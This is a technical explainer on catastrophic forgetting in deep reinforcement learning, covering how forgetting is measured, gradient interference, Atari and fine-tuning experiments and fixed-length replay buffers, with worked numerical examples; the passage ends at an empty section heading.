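# Catastrophic forgetting in deep reinforcement learning and the use of replay windows to limit it

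## How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns, and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier situations when a neural network is trained on later ones, even though one network could handle both. It can happen in any network whose training data arrive in sequence. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is especially prone to it because the program's own behavior determines which data it sees next. The most common safeguard is a replay buffer, a store of past experience on which the program keeps retraining. The most common kind keeps a fixed-length window of the most recent items and drops the oldest. A longer window preserves old skills for longer but makes the program train on more outdated data.

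### States, rewards and values

At each step in its environment, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state s (for example, a car's position relative to a parking space), picks an action a, and receives a numerical reward r and the next state s'. These four items make up one transition. A run of consecutive transitions, often a whole episode, is a trajectory. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a function that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

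Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward. When the interaction has no natural end, a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

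A value function estimates the discounted reward an agent will receive in the future. The most important one here is Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. With accurate Q-values, the agent could take the highest-valued action in every state. Deep reinforcement learning uses a multi-layer neural network to represent the value function, the policy or both.

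Q-learning is the standard way to learn such values from single transitions. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, give its training target as

y = r + γ max Q(s', a'),

where the maximum runs over all actions a' available in the next state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the car earns a reward of 1 for edging toward the space. In the new state the network estimates 2 for braking, 5 for steering left and 3 for reversing. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network's estimate for the action just taken was 4, it was 1.5 too low.

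A learner that stored its values in a table, with a step size of 0.1, would raise that entry from 4 to 4.15 and leave every other entry unchanged. A neural network instead takes a gradient step to reduce the squared error, here 2.25. This step changes weights that also determine the network's estimates for other states, so training on one situation can make its estimates for another less accurate.

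Only 1 of the 5.5 in that target came from the environment. The other 4.5 comes from the network's own estimate of future reward, so researchers call it a bootstrapped target. If the network's estimate for steering left later changes to 7, the same recorded transition will produce a target of 7.3. Most algorithms compute the estimate with a slightly older copy of the network, called the target network, so that the target does not shift with every update.

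The Q-learning update does not depend on which policy chose the action or on what the agent did next in s'. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning it can learn from transitions produced by older or entirely different policies. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network, and it suits problems with a small set of discrete actions, such as Atari games. SAC (soft actor-critic) is also off-policy, but it trains a separate policy network alongside its Q-network, so it can handle continuous actions such as steering angles.

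PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy. It collects a batch of experience with its current policy, uses the batch to update that policy, with a clipping rule to restrain the size of the update, and then discards the batch. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that gradients computed from an outdated policy's experience may be a poor guide to improving the current one. PPO therefore needs more data, because every round of updates requires new interaction with the environment.

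A replay buffer stores past transitions or trajectories. An off-policy agent adds new experience to the buffer and draws training batches from it, usually at random.

### What counts as a changing environment

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the rewards and the rules of the environment stay fixed, while continual reinforcement learning lets them change. In the most general form given by Pan and colleagues, every component of the decision process has a time index and may change. The benchmarks that researchers run are more limited. They present a sequence of stationary tasks, which often differ only in their rewards and dynamics. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies the changes by scope, meaning which components change, and by driver, meaning what makes them change.

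The timing of the change probably matters more when deciding how long to keep old experience. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) distinguishes abrupt switches, gradual drift and regimes that recur. The paper covers agents whose weights stay frozen and which adapt only through the interaction history in their input, but the distinction also applies to replay buffers. When a goal suddenly moves, all the stored rewards for reaching the old goal become wrong at once. If a robot's joints slowly wear, its records gradually become less accurate, with no obvious date at which to discard them. Recurring regimes are awkward because the agent may need experience it has already discarded.

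The training data can also shift within a single unchanging game, because an agent reaches new states and stops visiting old ones as its policy improves. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes reinforcement learning as inherently continual for this reason. An agent can therefore forget even when it trains on only one task.

### Forgetting, task conflict and loss of plasticity

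The first clear demonstrations of catastrophic forgetting came from psychology. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 single-digit addition problems involving a one until it answered them all correctly, and then trained it on 17 involving a two. After one round on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets.

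In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen gave the network a task from a study of human memory, in which people learned one list of paired items and then a second list that paired the same cues with new items. After the same amount of training on the second list, people still got 50% of the first list right, while the network got almost none of it right. The network learned both lists completely when it was trained on them together. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in models of recognition memory and found that adding hidden units did not reduce them. McCloskey and Cohen named the effect catastrophic interference, though it is now more often called catastrophic forgetting.

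The second half of the definition rests on a comparison with joint training, which Nolle and colleagues ran for deep reinforcement learning. Their simulated car had to learn perpendicular parking, then diagonal parking at 25° and at 50°, then parallel parking, with 500,000 steps on each. As soon as PPO moved to the 25° spaces, its success at perpendicular parking fell drastically while its success on the new task climbed. They then trained fresh agents for two million steps with a randomly chosen task in every episode. These agents reached success rates close to those of agents trained on each task alone. Parallel parking was hard for every algorithm even in isolation, so matching those agents did not always mean a high success rate. One network could evidently hold all four skills, and PPO lost the earlier ones because of the order of the training data.

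No order of training helps when two tasks look the same to the agent but require different actions. Kessler and colleagues give the example of a small maze of four rooms. In one task the goal is in the room below the agent's starting point, and in another it is in the room to the left. The agent sees the same thing in both, but the best first move differs, so no single set of Q-values can be right for both tasks. A replay buffer with data from both would contain the same state and action with contradictory rewards.

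Kessler and colleagues also demonstrate this with images that each contain two digits. The first task is to name the top-left digit, and the second is to name the bottom-right one. A network with a single output layer lost almost 100% of its performance on the first task, even with established methods against forgetting, whereas a network with a separate output layer for each task handled both. They call this problem "interference", though "task conflict" is less ambiguous. Solving it requires some way of indicating to the network which task it faces, which a longer memory does not provide.

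Loss of plasticity is nearly the opposite of forgetting. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) uses the term for cases where training on a sequence of tasks impairs a network's ability to adapt to new information. The network may be unable to reduce its training error after the data change or, more subtly, may generalize badly to inputs it has not seen. In either case, it may retain all its old skills.

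*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) notes that work on continual learning has historically emphasized stability (keeping old competence) more than plasticity (the capacity to learn new things). The two goals conflict. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018), Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues observe that a model held tightly to its earlier tasks forgets less but struggles more with the next one. They call this struggle intransigence, which a forgetting score alone does not measure. They calculate it by taking the accuracy on the newest task of a reference model trained on all the data at once and subtracting the sequential learner's accuracy on that task.

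### Backward transfer and the forgetting score

Most of the measures start from one table. Let R(j, i) be the agent's performance on task i after it has trained through task j, with T tasks in all. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set this up for image classifiers and filled the table with test accuracies. In reinforcement learning the entries are success rates or normalized rewards. Here are invented success rates for an agent on three tasks:

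| Stage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After task 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After task 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| After task 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Backward transfer is the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over the tasks before the last, where R(T, i) is the final score on task i and R(i, i) is the score right after the agent trained on it. The score on task 1 fell from 0.90 to 0.30 and the score on task 2 from 0.80 to 0.50, so backward transfer is (−0.60 − 0.30)/2 = −0.45. The forgetting score has the opposite sign, so it is 0.45. A positive backward transfer would mean that later training had improved earlier skills. PPO's backward transfer in the parking experiment was −0.904, where −1 means going from certain success to certain failure on every earlier task.

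The order of the indices in R(i, j) is easy to mix up. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato put the training stage first, as here. Nolle and colleagues print the same formula but describe R(i, j) as performance on task i after learning task j. Taken literally, that description would make the formula compare scores on the wrong tasks.

Published forgetting scores are also hard to compare because they are calculated differently. Chaudhry and colleagues measure the drop from the best score the model ever reached on a task. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7 after training on that task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each later task. Forgetting is 0.3 by their measure, but would be 0.2 if measured from the accuracy right after training on the first task. Pan and colleagues' formula counts any improvement as zero, so a gain on one task cannot offset a loss on another.

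The divisor also varies. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, averages forgetting over all the tasks, including the last, which the agent has had no chance to forget. By this formula, the agent in the table scores 0.90/3 = 0.30 instead of 0.45.

### Forward transfer and the worst case

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on later tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it by taking the agent's score on each task just before it starts training on that task and subtracting the score of a randomly initialized network. In the table, the agent scored 0.15 on task 2 after training on task 1, and 0.25 on task 3 after training on task 2, while the untrained network scored 0.05 on each. The average gain is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. *CORA* (2021), a set of benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning, uses a similar measure,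 partly because comparing against an agent trained separately on each task roughly doubles the computation.

Wołczyk and colleagues measure forward transfer by comparing the experienced agent with a fresh agent that learns only the new task. They average each agent's success rate over the whole period of training on that task, subtract the fresh agent's average from the experienced agent's, and divide the result by the gap between the fresh agent's average and a perfect score of 1. If the experienced agent averages 0.6 and the fresh one 0.5, forward transfer is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This captures faster learning, which the before-training score does not measure, because an agent may be unable to do a new task at first and still learn it in half the usual time.

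All of these measures except the learning-curve version use only tests made between tasks. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every update and found large, temporary drops in accuracy just after each switch to a new task. For each earlier task, they take the lowest accuracy since the model learned it, then average these minima. Worst-case accuracy is the weighted sum of this average and the accuracy on the current task, with weights 1 − 1/k and 1/k respectively, where k is the number of tasks so far, including the current one.

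Suppose the agent in the table had fallen to 0.10 on task 1 early in task 2, and to 0.20 on task 2 early in task 3, before partly recovering. Its average minimum would be 0.15, and its worst-case accuracy at the end would be 0.85/3 + (2/3) × 0.15, or about 0.38, while its ordinary final average is 0.55.

Real gaps can be far wider. In one experiment by De Lange and colleagues, a model trained with replay on a sequence of 20 image tasks finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but its average minimum accuracy on the earlier tasks was 0.5%. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, the minimum appeared to be 3.6%. An agent that has to act while it is still learning would have to act during those drops in performance.

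Forward and backward transfer are hard to tell apart when tasks repeat. If the agent returns to task 1 after task 3, then task 3 comes after one visit to task 1 and before another, so *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) does not separate the two kinds of transfer numerically. In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) still measure forgetting in this case by comparing the score at the end of a task's first round of training with the score just before its second round begins.

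### Why low forgetting can mean nothing

Suppose a second agent fails to learn any of the three tasks, so that every cell of its table is 0.05. Its backward transfer and forgetting score are both zero. That forgetting score is much better than the first agent's, even though the second agent's final average is 0.05 and the first agent's is 0.55. Because success rates cannot go below zero, an agent cannot lose more on a task than it once had, so an agent whose success rates are always low will also have a low forgetting score.

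In published results, an agent can show little forgetting because it learned little. Alyahya and colleagues trained three agents (their own ARROW, DreamerV3 and a variant of SAC) on a sequence of six Atari games, with equal replay memory. They scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level ARROW reaches when trained on one game alone. With the games in reverse order, the SAC variant had the lowest median forgetting, 0.217, compared with 0.264 for ARROW and 0.893 for DreamerV3. But its median final score across the games was −0.014, slightly worse than random, while ARROW's was 0.811. Alyahya and colleagues say that the SAC variant had largely failed to learn the games and had nothing to forget.

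When the forgetting score averages over all the tasks, adding it to the final average performance gives the agent's average score at the end of each task's own training. For the agent in the table, this is 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85. On the 20-task robot sequence of Wołczyk and colleagues, an agent that simply trained on each task in turn had a forgetting score of 0.73 and a final success rate of 0.05, so its success rate had averaged about 0.78 at the end of training on each task. Another agent, which kept every past sample in its replay buffer, had a forgetting score of only 0.07, but its final success rate was 0.12, so it had averaged only 0.19 at the end of training on each task.

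## Why training on new experience erases old competence

A neural network computes all its outputs from the same weights, so correcting one output also changes others. A short derivation gives the size of that change.

### Gradient interference

Let V(x) be a network's output on input x. Suppose the network takes one training step on an input b with target y, so its error there is δ = y − V(b). A gradient step on half the squared error changes the weights by

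Δw = α δ ∇V(b),

where α is the learning rate and the gradient ∇V(b) lists how strongly the output on b responds to each weight. If the step is small, the output on another input a changes by

ΔV(a) ≈ α δ ∇V(a)·∇V(b).

The last term is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is zero if the outputs on a and b rely on different weights, as in a table, and usually large if they rely on the same ones. This side effect is called gradient interference. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) derives the same relation for Q-networks and calls the effect churn.

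Interference can help when the network's outputs on both the training input and *a* are too high, because a step that lowers one also lowers the other. But if the network already gets *a* exactly right, any change to that output makes it worse, so training on other inputs cannot improve a mastered skill. Removing all interference would not be a good solution, because generalization depends on it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network with no interference between states cannot extrapolate at all.

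Forgetting can occur in a model with only two weights. The model's output is the weighted sum of a state's features. State a has features (1, 1) and target 1, and state b has features (1, 0) and target 0. With starting weights of (0.5, 0.5), the output is 1 on a, which is correct, and 0.5 on b, which is too high. The gradient of a linear model's output with respect to its weights is the list of features, so the inner product of the gradients for a and b is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.

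Training now uses b alone, with a learning rate of 0.1. The error is −0.5, so the first step takes the weights to (0.45, 0.5). The output on b falls to 0.45, and the output on a falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, to 0.95. Each further step shrinks the first weight by a tenth of its current value. The second weight doesn't change, because b's second feature is 0. As the first weight approaches 0, b's output approaches its target and a's output approaches 0.5.

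The model could have learned b without forgetting a, since weights of (0, 1) give 1 on a and 0 on b. Alternating between the two states reaches those weights, because steps on b lower the first weight and steps on a raise the second to compensate. After 100 steps on each state, the weights are about (0.01, 0.99). The output on a dips to about 0.85 during training, then recovers. If a and b had identical features and different targets, no weights would fit both, and the problem would be task conflict.

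Lan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-efficient Reinforcement Learning with Value-based Knowledge Consolidation*, produced the same failure in a neural network. They trained it to fit sin(πx) for x between 0 and 1, which it did almost perfectly, and then for x between 1 and 2. After the second stage, it fit the second half of the curve but no longer fit the first. They attributed this to a mismatch of objectives, because the loss in the second stage measures error only on the recent data and so does not penalize errors on the first half.

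### Why the data shift even in a fixed environment

A reinforcement learning agent can train on only one kind of experience even when its task stays the same, because successive states resemble each other. For example, a car on a long left-hand bend produces a long run of transitions about left-hand bends. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) warns that a learner trained on such correlated data may fit the recent data and overwrite what it learned before. This is why agents commonly replay stored transitions in random order.

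The mix of states also changes as the policy improves. It changes too as the agent explores less, as Bagus and Gepperth (2022) note in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*. Lan and colleagues tracked the consequences in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They picked one state at random and recorded which action DQN rated highest there over 100,000 training steps. The agent kept forgetting and relearning the best action with a buffer of only 32 transitions, but rarely did so with a buffer of 10,000.

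*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) gives bootstrapping as another reason why a single task can behave like a sequence of tasks. Bootstrapped targets change whenever the network's estimates change, so an error in one state's value can spread to the states that lead to it. Suppose a third state, c, always leads to state a from the two-weight example, with no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.9. While the output on a is at its correct value of 1, c's target is 0.9. Once training on b has lowered a's output to 0.5, c's target is 0.45. Training on c now teaches the network a wrong value, although the environment has not changed.

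Tang and Berseth describe how such changes can build on each other. A change in the value estimates alters which actions the policy favors, and a change in the policy alters the values the network should be estimating. Both changes then bias the next update.

Shifting data and moving targets do not fully explain forgetting, however. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes an agent's highest-rated action. For a variant of DQN on Atari games, one update on 32 transitions changed that action in about 9% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change it in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

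To find the cause of the churn, Schaul and colleagues trained agents for 50 million frames and then held the data distribution fixed. In a second version, they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns the agent had observed. The churn stayed about as high in both cases and fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They think the most likely cause is deep learning with noisy updates.

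Shifting data probably matter because they determine whether the damage gets repaired. In the two-weight example, every step on b harms a, but continued steps on a undo the harm. Churn can also help exploration. Schaul and colleagues' agents changed their preferred actions so frequently that they could often explore well enough without any deliberate random actions.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a broader definition of forgetting, in which a learner trains on samples of its own predictions. These samples contain nothing new to the learner, so if its predictions change on average, it has lost information. By this measure, gradient descent forgets even on data from a fixed distribution, but exact Bayesian updating does not. For DQN on a pole-balancing task, forgetting rose and fell with the training loss. In the paper's regression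 experiments, networks with a moderate amount of forgetting learned fastest. These results do not show that catastrophic forgetting is useful, because the definition does not measure performance on earlier situations.

### Interference under temporal-difference learning

Bootstrapping also seems to affect how much interference a network develops. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) studied temporal-difference learning, the family of methods, including Q-learning, that train on bootstrapped targets. In one set of experiments, an agent had to classify an image it could see only through a small window. For up to 20 steps, it could move the window to reveal more of the image or guess a label. The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers on the same images. They varied network size and the amount of data, and compared interference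 with the generalization gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images.

Among the classifiers, networks with more interference had a wider gap, with a correlation above 0.9. Among the agents that learned values, the networks with the least interference had the widest gap, given enough data. This pattern was weaker, and Bengio and colleagues found no clear trend when they pooled the runs across all amounts of data.

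They then used three Atari games to measure how an update on one state changes the loss on states up to 30 steps before or after it. When the network trained toward an expert agent's fixed estimates, the loss on nearby states also fell. With Q-learning's own moving targets, this drop was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimizers the loss rose slightly.

Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the signs of the errors. Neighboring states look alike, so an update on one usually moves the outputs on both in the same direction, which helps both only if their errors have the same sign. In one of their examples, with no rewards and no discounting, the estimates along a trajectory are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. Each target is the next state's estimate, so the errors alternate between +1 and −1. An update that moves all the estimates together improves half of them and worsens the other half. If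 the estimates were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the errors would be just as large but all have the same sign, so the update could improve every estimate.

On this account, temporal-difference training pushes a network toward behaving like a lookup table, so each update affects other states less, but the network also generalizes less. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* later reports the same tendency. It also finds that updates affect other states more in networks trained with policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities directly.

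This is compatible with the churn that Schaul and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. If two actions have almost equal values, a tiny change can reverse their order. Schaul and colleagues found less churn in agents trained to keep the values of different actions further apart. The interference that remains probably still does harm. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a measure of interference for methods such as DQN and found that it correlates with unstable performance across a variety of network architectures.

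### Forgetting within a single Atari game

In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning one part of a game damages play in another. Researchers had long treated each Atari game as one task. The team trained an agent until its score stopped improving, then copied its network into a second agent, called the Memento agent. This agent started every episode from the position where the first had reached its highest score and trained only on what came after. Because the two agents had separate weights, learning the later part of the game could not damage play in the earlier part.

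Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and traps with few rewards, gave the clearest result. The original agent, a version of Rainbow (an improved DQN) with an added exploration bonus, got stuck at a score of about 6,600, while the Memento agent reached up to 14,500. The original agent's replay buffer contained experience from beyond the point where it got stuck, so the agent had reached the later part of the game but had failed to learn from it.

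Across the whole Atari suite, the Memento version of Rainbow (without the exploration bonus) improved on the original in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. The median gain for DQN was 17%. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long gained only 3.3%. Doubling the size of its network gained 7.4%, although the gain is listed as zero in a caption in the paper's appendix. So neither extra training nor extra capacity can account for most of the improvement.

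The design does not completely isolate interference. A Memento agent gets all its experience from the later part of the game, whereas the original agent has to play through the earlier part every time, and some of the gain may come from this difference. When Fedus and colleagues started the Memento agent from a variety of high-scoring positions instead of one, the median gain fell to 11.9%, though more of the games improved.

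Their second experiment measures interference more directly. They divided four games into segments by score, trained the network on one segment at a time, and checked its prediction errors on the others. They kept the target network fixed, which rules out moving targets as the cause of the interference. In Pong, training on any segment generally reduced the errors on every segment. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments hurt predictions on earlier ones more than the reverse.

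These results match the first experiment. The Memento agent made little progress in Pong and Q*bert, where learning mostly carried over between segments, and clear progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout, where learning in one segment hurt performance in others. Four games are a small sample, but the agreement makes interference a much more convincing explanation for the plateaus.

The Rainbow agents had replay buffers throughout, but these evidently did not prevent the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, Fedus and colleagues found that the agent's training batches came almost entirely from the first segment of the game early on, then from several segments at once, and later mainly from the last. Rainbow makes such swings worse because it samples transitions with large prediction errors more often. But even with uniform sampling, the mix of training data can shift as the agent spends more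 time in newly discovered parts of the game.

### Separating forgetting from task conflict

Comparing training in sequence with joint training, as in the parking experiment, separates the effect of the order from any conflict between the tasks. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, did this with three tasks in DMLab, a set of first-person 3D environments. They trained a separate network on each task, one network on all three tasks at once, and one network on the tasks in turn, repeating the cycle. The amount of experience per task was the same throughout. The scores below are average rewards over the whole of training:

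| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Rooms with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |

When one network trained on all three tasks together, it scored as well as the separate networks or slightly better. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some image processing and basic habits such as moving around. If the tasks conflicted, or if the network were too small for all three, training on them together should have lowered the scores. The same network scored 43% to 47% lower when it trained on the tasks in turn, so the order of the data was responsible.

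These averages include the time before the agent first trained on the second and third tasks, which lowers the sequential scores for those two, so they do not measure forgetting alone. The first task is unaffected by this, and its drop from 32.35 to 17.99 is just as steep. The learning curves also show performance on each task falling as soon as training moved to another one. Rolnick and colleagues' remedy, CLEAR, mixes replayed and new experience.

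### Task similarity

An agent can forget an old task even when the new one closely resembles it. The parking tasks of Nolle and colleagues differed only in the angle of the spaces, yet Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a world model (a learned simulator of the environment), forgot the earlier ones much as PPO did. Nolle and colleagues suggest that what the world model learns about how the car moves may carry over to new tasks, but that the policy is still specific to one task. Agents also did worse on the later tasks when they began with parallel parking. This may be because parallel parking, the hardest task, had left them with unhelpful behaviors.

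The formula for gradient interference suggests why task similarity might have a mixed effect. Interference depends on how much the two tasks' gradients overlap, multiplied by the network's error on the new task. Unrelated tasks have little overlap, so training on one barely affects the other. Nearly identical tasks overlap heavily, but the network already does well on the new one and has only small errors to correct. As a rough illustration, let the overlap be s and the error 1 − s, where s runs from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. Their product is largest at s = 0.5, when the tasks are moderately similar.

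Some experiments with neural networks found the most forgetting when tasks were moderately similar, including studies from 2020 and 2021 cited in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023). *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) summarizes theoretical work on linear regression that found the same pattern when the learner sees each task once. When tasks keep returning, however, highly similar tasks cause the most forgetting. In models with little spare capacity, forgetting keeps growing as the tasks become more different.

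Graham's own study, a master's thesis, looked for the relationship in reinforcement learning but found no clear one. The agent had to cross a network of connected points in as few steps as possible. It trained for 2,500 episodes on one network and 2,500 on an altered version, and Graham measured how much its path length on the original had changed. She ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity. At the two simpler levels, the average change was largest when the networks were either very similar or very different, the opposite of the pattern in neural networks. At the most complex level, similarity made no visible difference. The results varied widely, and Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own.

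This result is probably weak evidence about deep networks. Graham's agent stored its values in a table, so updating the value of one state could not change the value of another through shared weights. The agent could lose an old value only if the altered network had the same state and action and training overwrote that entry, which is closer to task conflict. Graham also counted any change in path length as forgetting, even if the path became shorter.

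### Losing skills during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task, can cause forgetting even if the only goal is to do well on the new task. Wołczyk and colleagues divide the new task's states into "close" ones, which the agent reaches soon after starting, and "far" ones, which it reaches only after getting through the close ones. Suppose a robot already knows how to pick up and place an object, but the new task requires it to open a drawer first. Until it can open the drawer, it never reaches the far states, where it would handle the object. It trains only on the drawer, and the shared weights drift away from what handling the object requires. By the time it can open the drawer, it may have forgotten how to pick up the object.

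Wołczyk and colleagues call this a state coverage gap. They tested it with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall. The pre-trained agent could do only the last two stages. During fine-tuning it lost both while learning the first two, and overall it learned no faster than an agent that started from scratch.

After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on the wall-pushing task, the network still assigned high probability to some of the correct actions, but its success rate had fallen to zero. Success requires a long chain of correct actions, so partial forgetting was enough to cause failure. When the agent eventually relearned the task, its policy was noticeably different. Larger networks did not prevent the forgetting, and it got worse when more of the task lay in the close states.

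Wołczyk and colleagues saw the same thing in Montezuma's Revenge, where they trained an agent from Room 7 onward and then fine-tuned it on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably before it learned to reach the room. After about 20 million steps, it began reaching the room again and its success rate started to recover, but never returned to its original level.

An agent can also lose skills it needs later in a task when it starts out reasonably good at every stage. Wołczyk and colleagues took a network that had learned NetHack, a dungeon game, by imitating 115 billion steps of play by a rule-based program. The network rarely got past the first level, although the program regularly went deeper. Wołczyk and colleagues call this an imperfect cloning gap. Fine-tuning therefore took place mostly on the first level, and the agent's play deteriorated. When they added a penalty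 for departing from the original network's behavior, the score rose from about 5,000 to over 10,000, so fine-tuning without the penalty had evidently been erasing abilities that the network could have built on.

Some of the skills an agent loses may not be worth keeping, but it can be hard to tell in advance which ones. In NetHack, ordinary fine-tuning led the agent to abandon Sokoban, a series of box-pushing puzzles that bring no immediate reward, for quicker gains. Solving the puzzles unlocks equipment that matters much later in the game.

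Reinforcement learning sometimes causes less forgetting than other kinds of training. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from given examples of correct answers, on three language-model tasks and one robotic task. Both methods improved performance on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning left scores on earlier benchmarks nearly unchanged. With either method, the amount of forgetting closely followed how far the model's output probabilities had moved from those of the starting model, and reinforcement learning moved them less. But Wołczyk and colleagues' agents had to learn stages they could not yet do at all, which probably required much larger changes.

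## How a fixed-length replay window works

A fixed-length replay window reduces forgetting by keeping each experience in the training data for a set number of steps, so the agent continues to train on situations it no longer encounters.

### Storing, overwriting and drawing

The window is a replay buffer with a fixed number of slots, N, known as its replay capacity. The agent repeats three operations:

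1. After each step in the environment, it stores the new transition in the next empty slot. If every slot is full, it overwrites the oldest transition.
2. At regular intervals, it draws a batch of B transitions at random, with every stored transition equally likely.
3. It makes one gradient update on that batch.

*Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (Fujita, 2025) describes the usual implementation, a circular buffer. A pointer marks the next slot to write to and returns to the first slot after reaching the last. With five slots, transition 6 replaces transition 1 and transition 7 replaces transition 2, which leaves transitions 3 to 7. The buffer replaces transitions by age alone, so it keeps an agent's only record of a rare success no longer than any other transition.

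### From 100 episodes to a million transitions

Experience replay dates from the early 1990s. Lin (1991), in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, tested it as one of three ways to speed up two slow learning algorithms. Lin's journal article *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992) used an agent that had to find food and avoid four enemies on a 25 by 25 grid. The basic algorithms trained on each experience once and then discarded it. Lin considered this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to obtain.

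Lin's agent kept its 100 most recent "lessons", each a complete episode. After every episode it replayed between 4 and 12 of them, each from its last step to its first. Lin's formula for choosing lessons favored recent ones. With 100 lessons in memory, the newest was about 20 times as likely to be chosen as the oldest, and the newest 50 received about 82% of the draws. Replay made learning significantly faster but made no significant difference to the agents' performance after 300 training episodes.

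Lin used replay to speed up learning. The limit of 100 saved time and memory and reduced the risk of training too often on the same experience, but it had little to do with forgetting. If an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, an agent that keeps replaying one of the exceptions will come to rate the action as harmless. Lin also warned that replay helps only if the environment's rules stay fixed or change slowly.

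In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues gave DQN a far longer window, a buffer of one million transitions, and sampled from it uniformly. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, note that algorithms building on DQN have often kept this size. Atari games run at 60 frames per second and DQN acts on every fourth frame, so a million transitions cover about 18.5 hours of play.

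### What shuffling achieves, and where it stops

A batch of 32 transitions drawn at random from a million contains moments spaced about 30,000 steps apart on average, instead of 32 nearly identical ones. The mix also changes slowly, because each new step replaces only one of the million transitions.

As with alternating between states a and b in the two-weight example, later batches correct the errors that earlier ones cause, but only for situations the window still contains. Kaplanis, Clopath and Shanahan (2020), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Timescale Replay*, point out that shuffling makes the training data behave like a fixed distribution only over the timescale of the buffer, and so prevents forgetting only over that period. Once the agent has overwritten its last transition from a situation, errors there no longer add to the loss. From then on, the skill decays as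 other updates disturb it, at a rate that depends on how strongly they interfere.

Kaplanis and colleagues demonstrated this with SAC agents that controlled simulated walking robots while gravity slowly increased. The agent with an ordinary window earned the highest reward under current gravity on one robot and tied for the highest on the other. But when tested at five strengths of gravity between 7 and 17 m/s², it did worst on both robots because it had forgotten the settings it trained on much earlier. A single network could learn good policies for the whole range when gravity varied at random during training. The results come from three runs per agent.

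### How long, how often and how old

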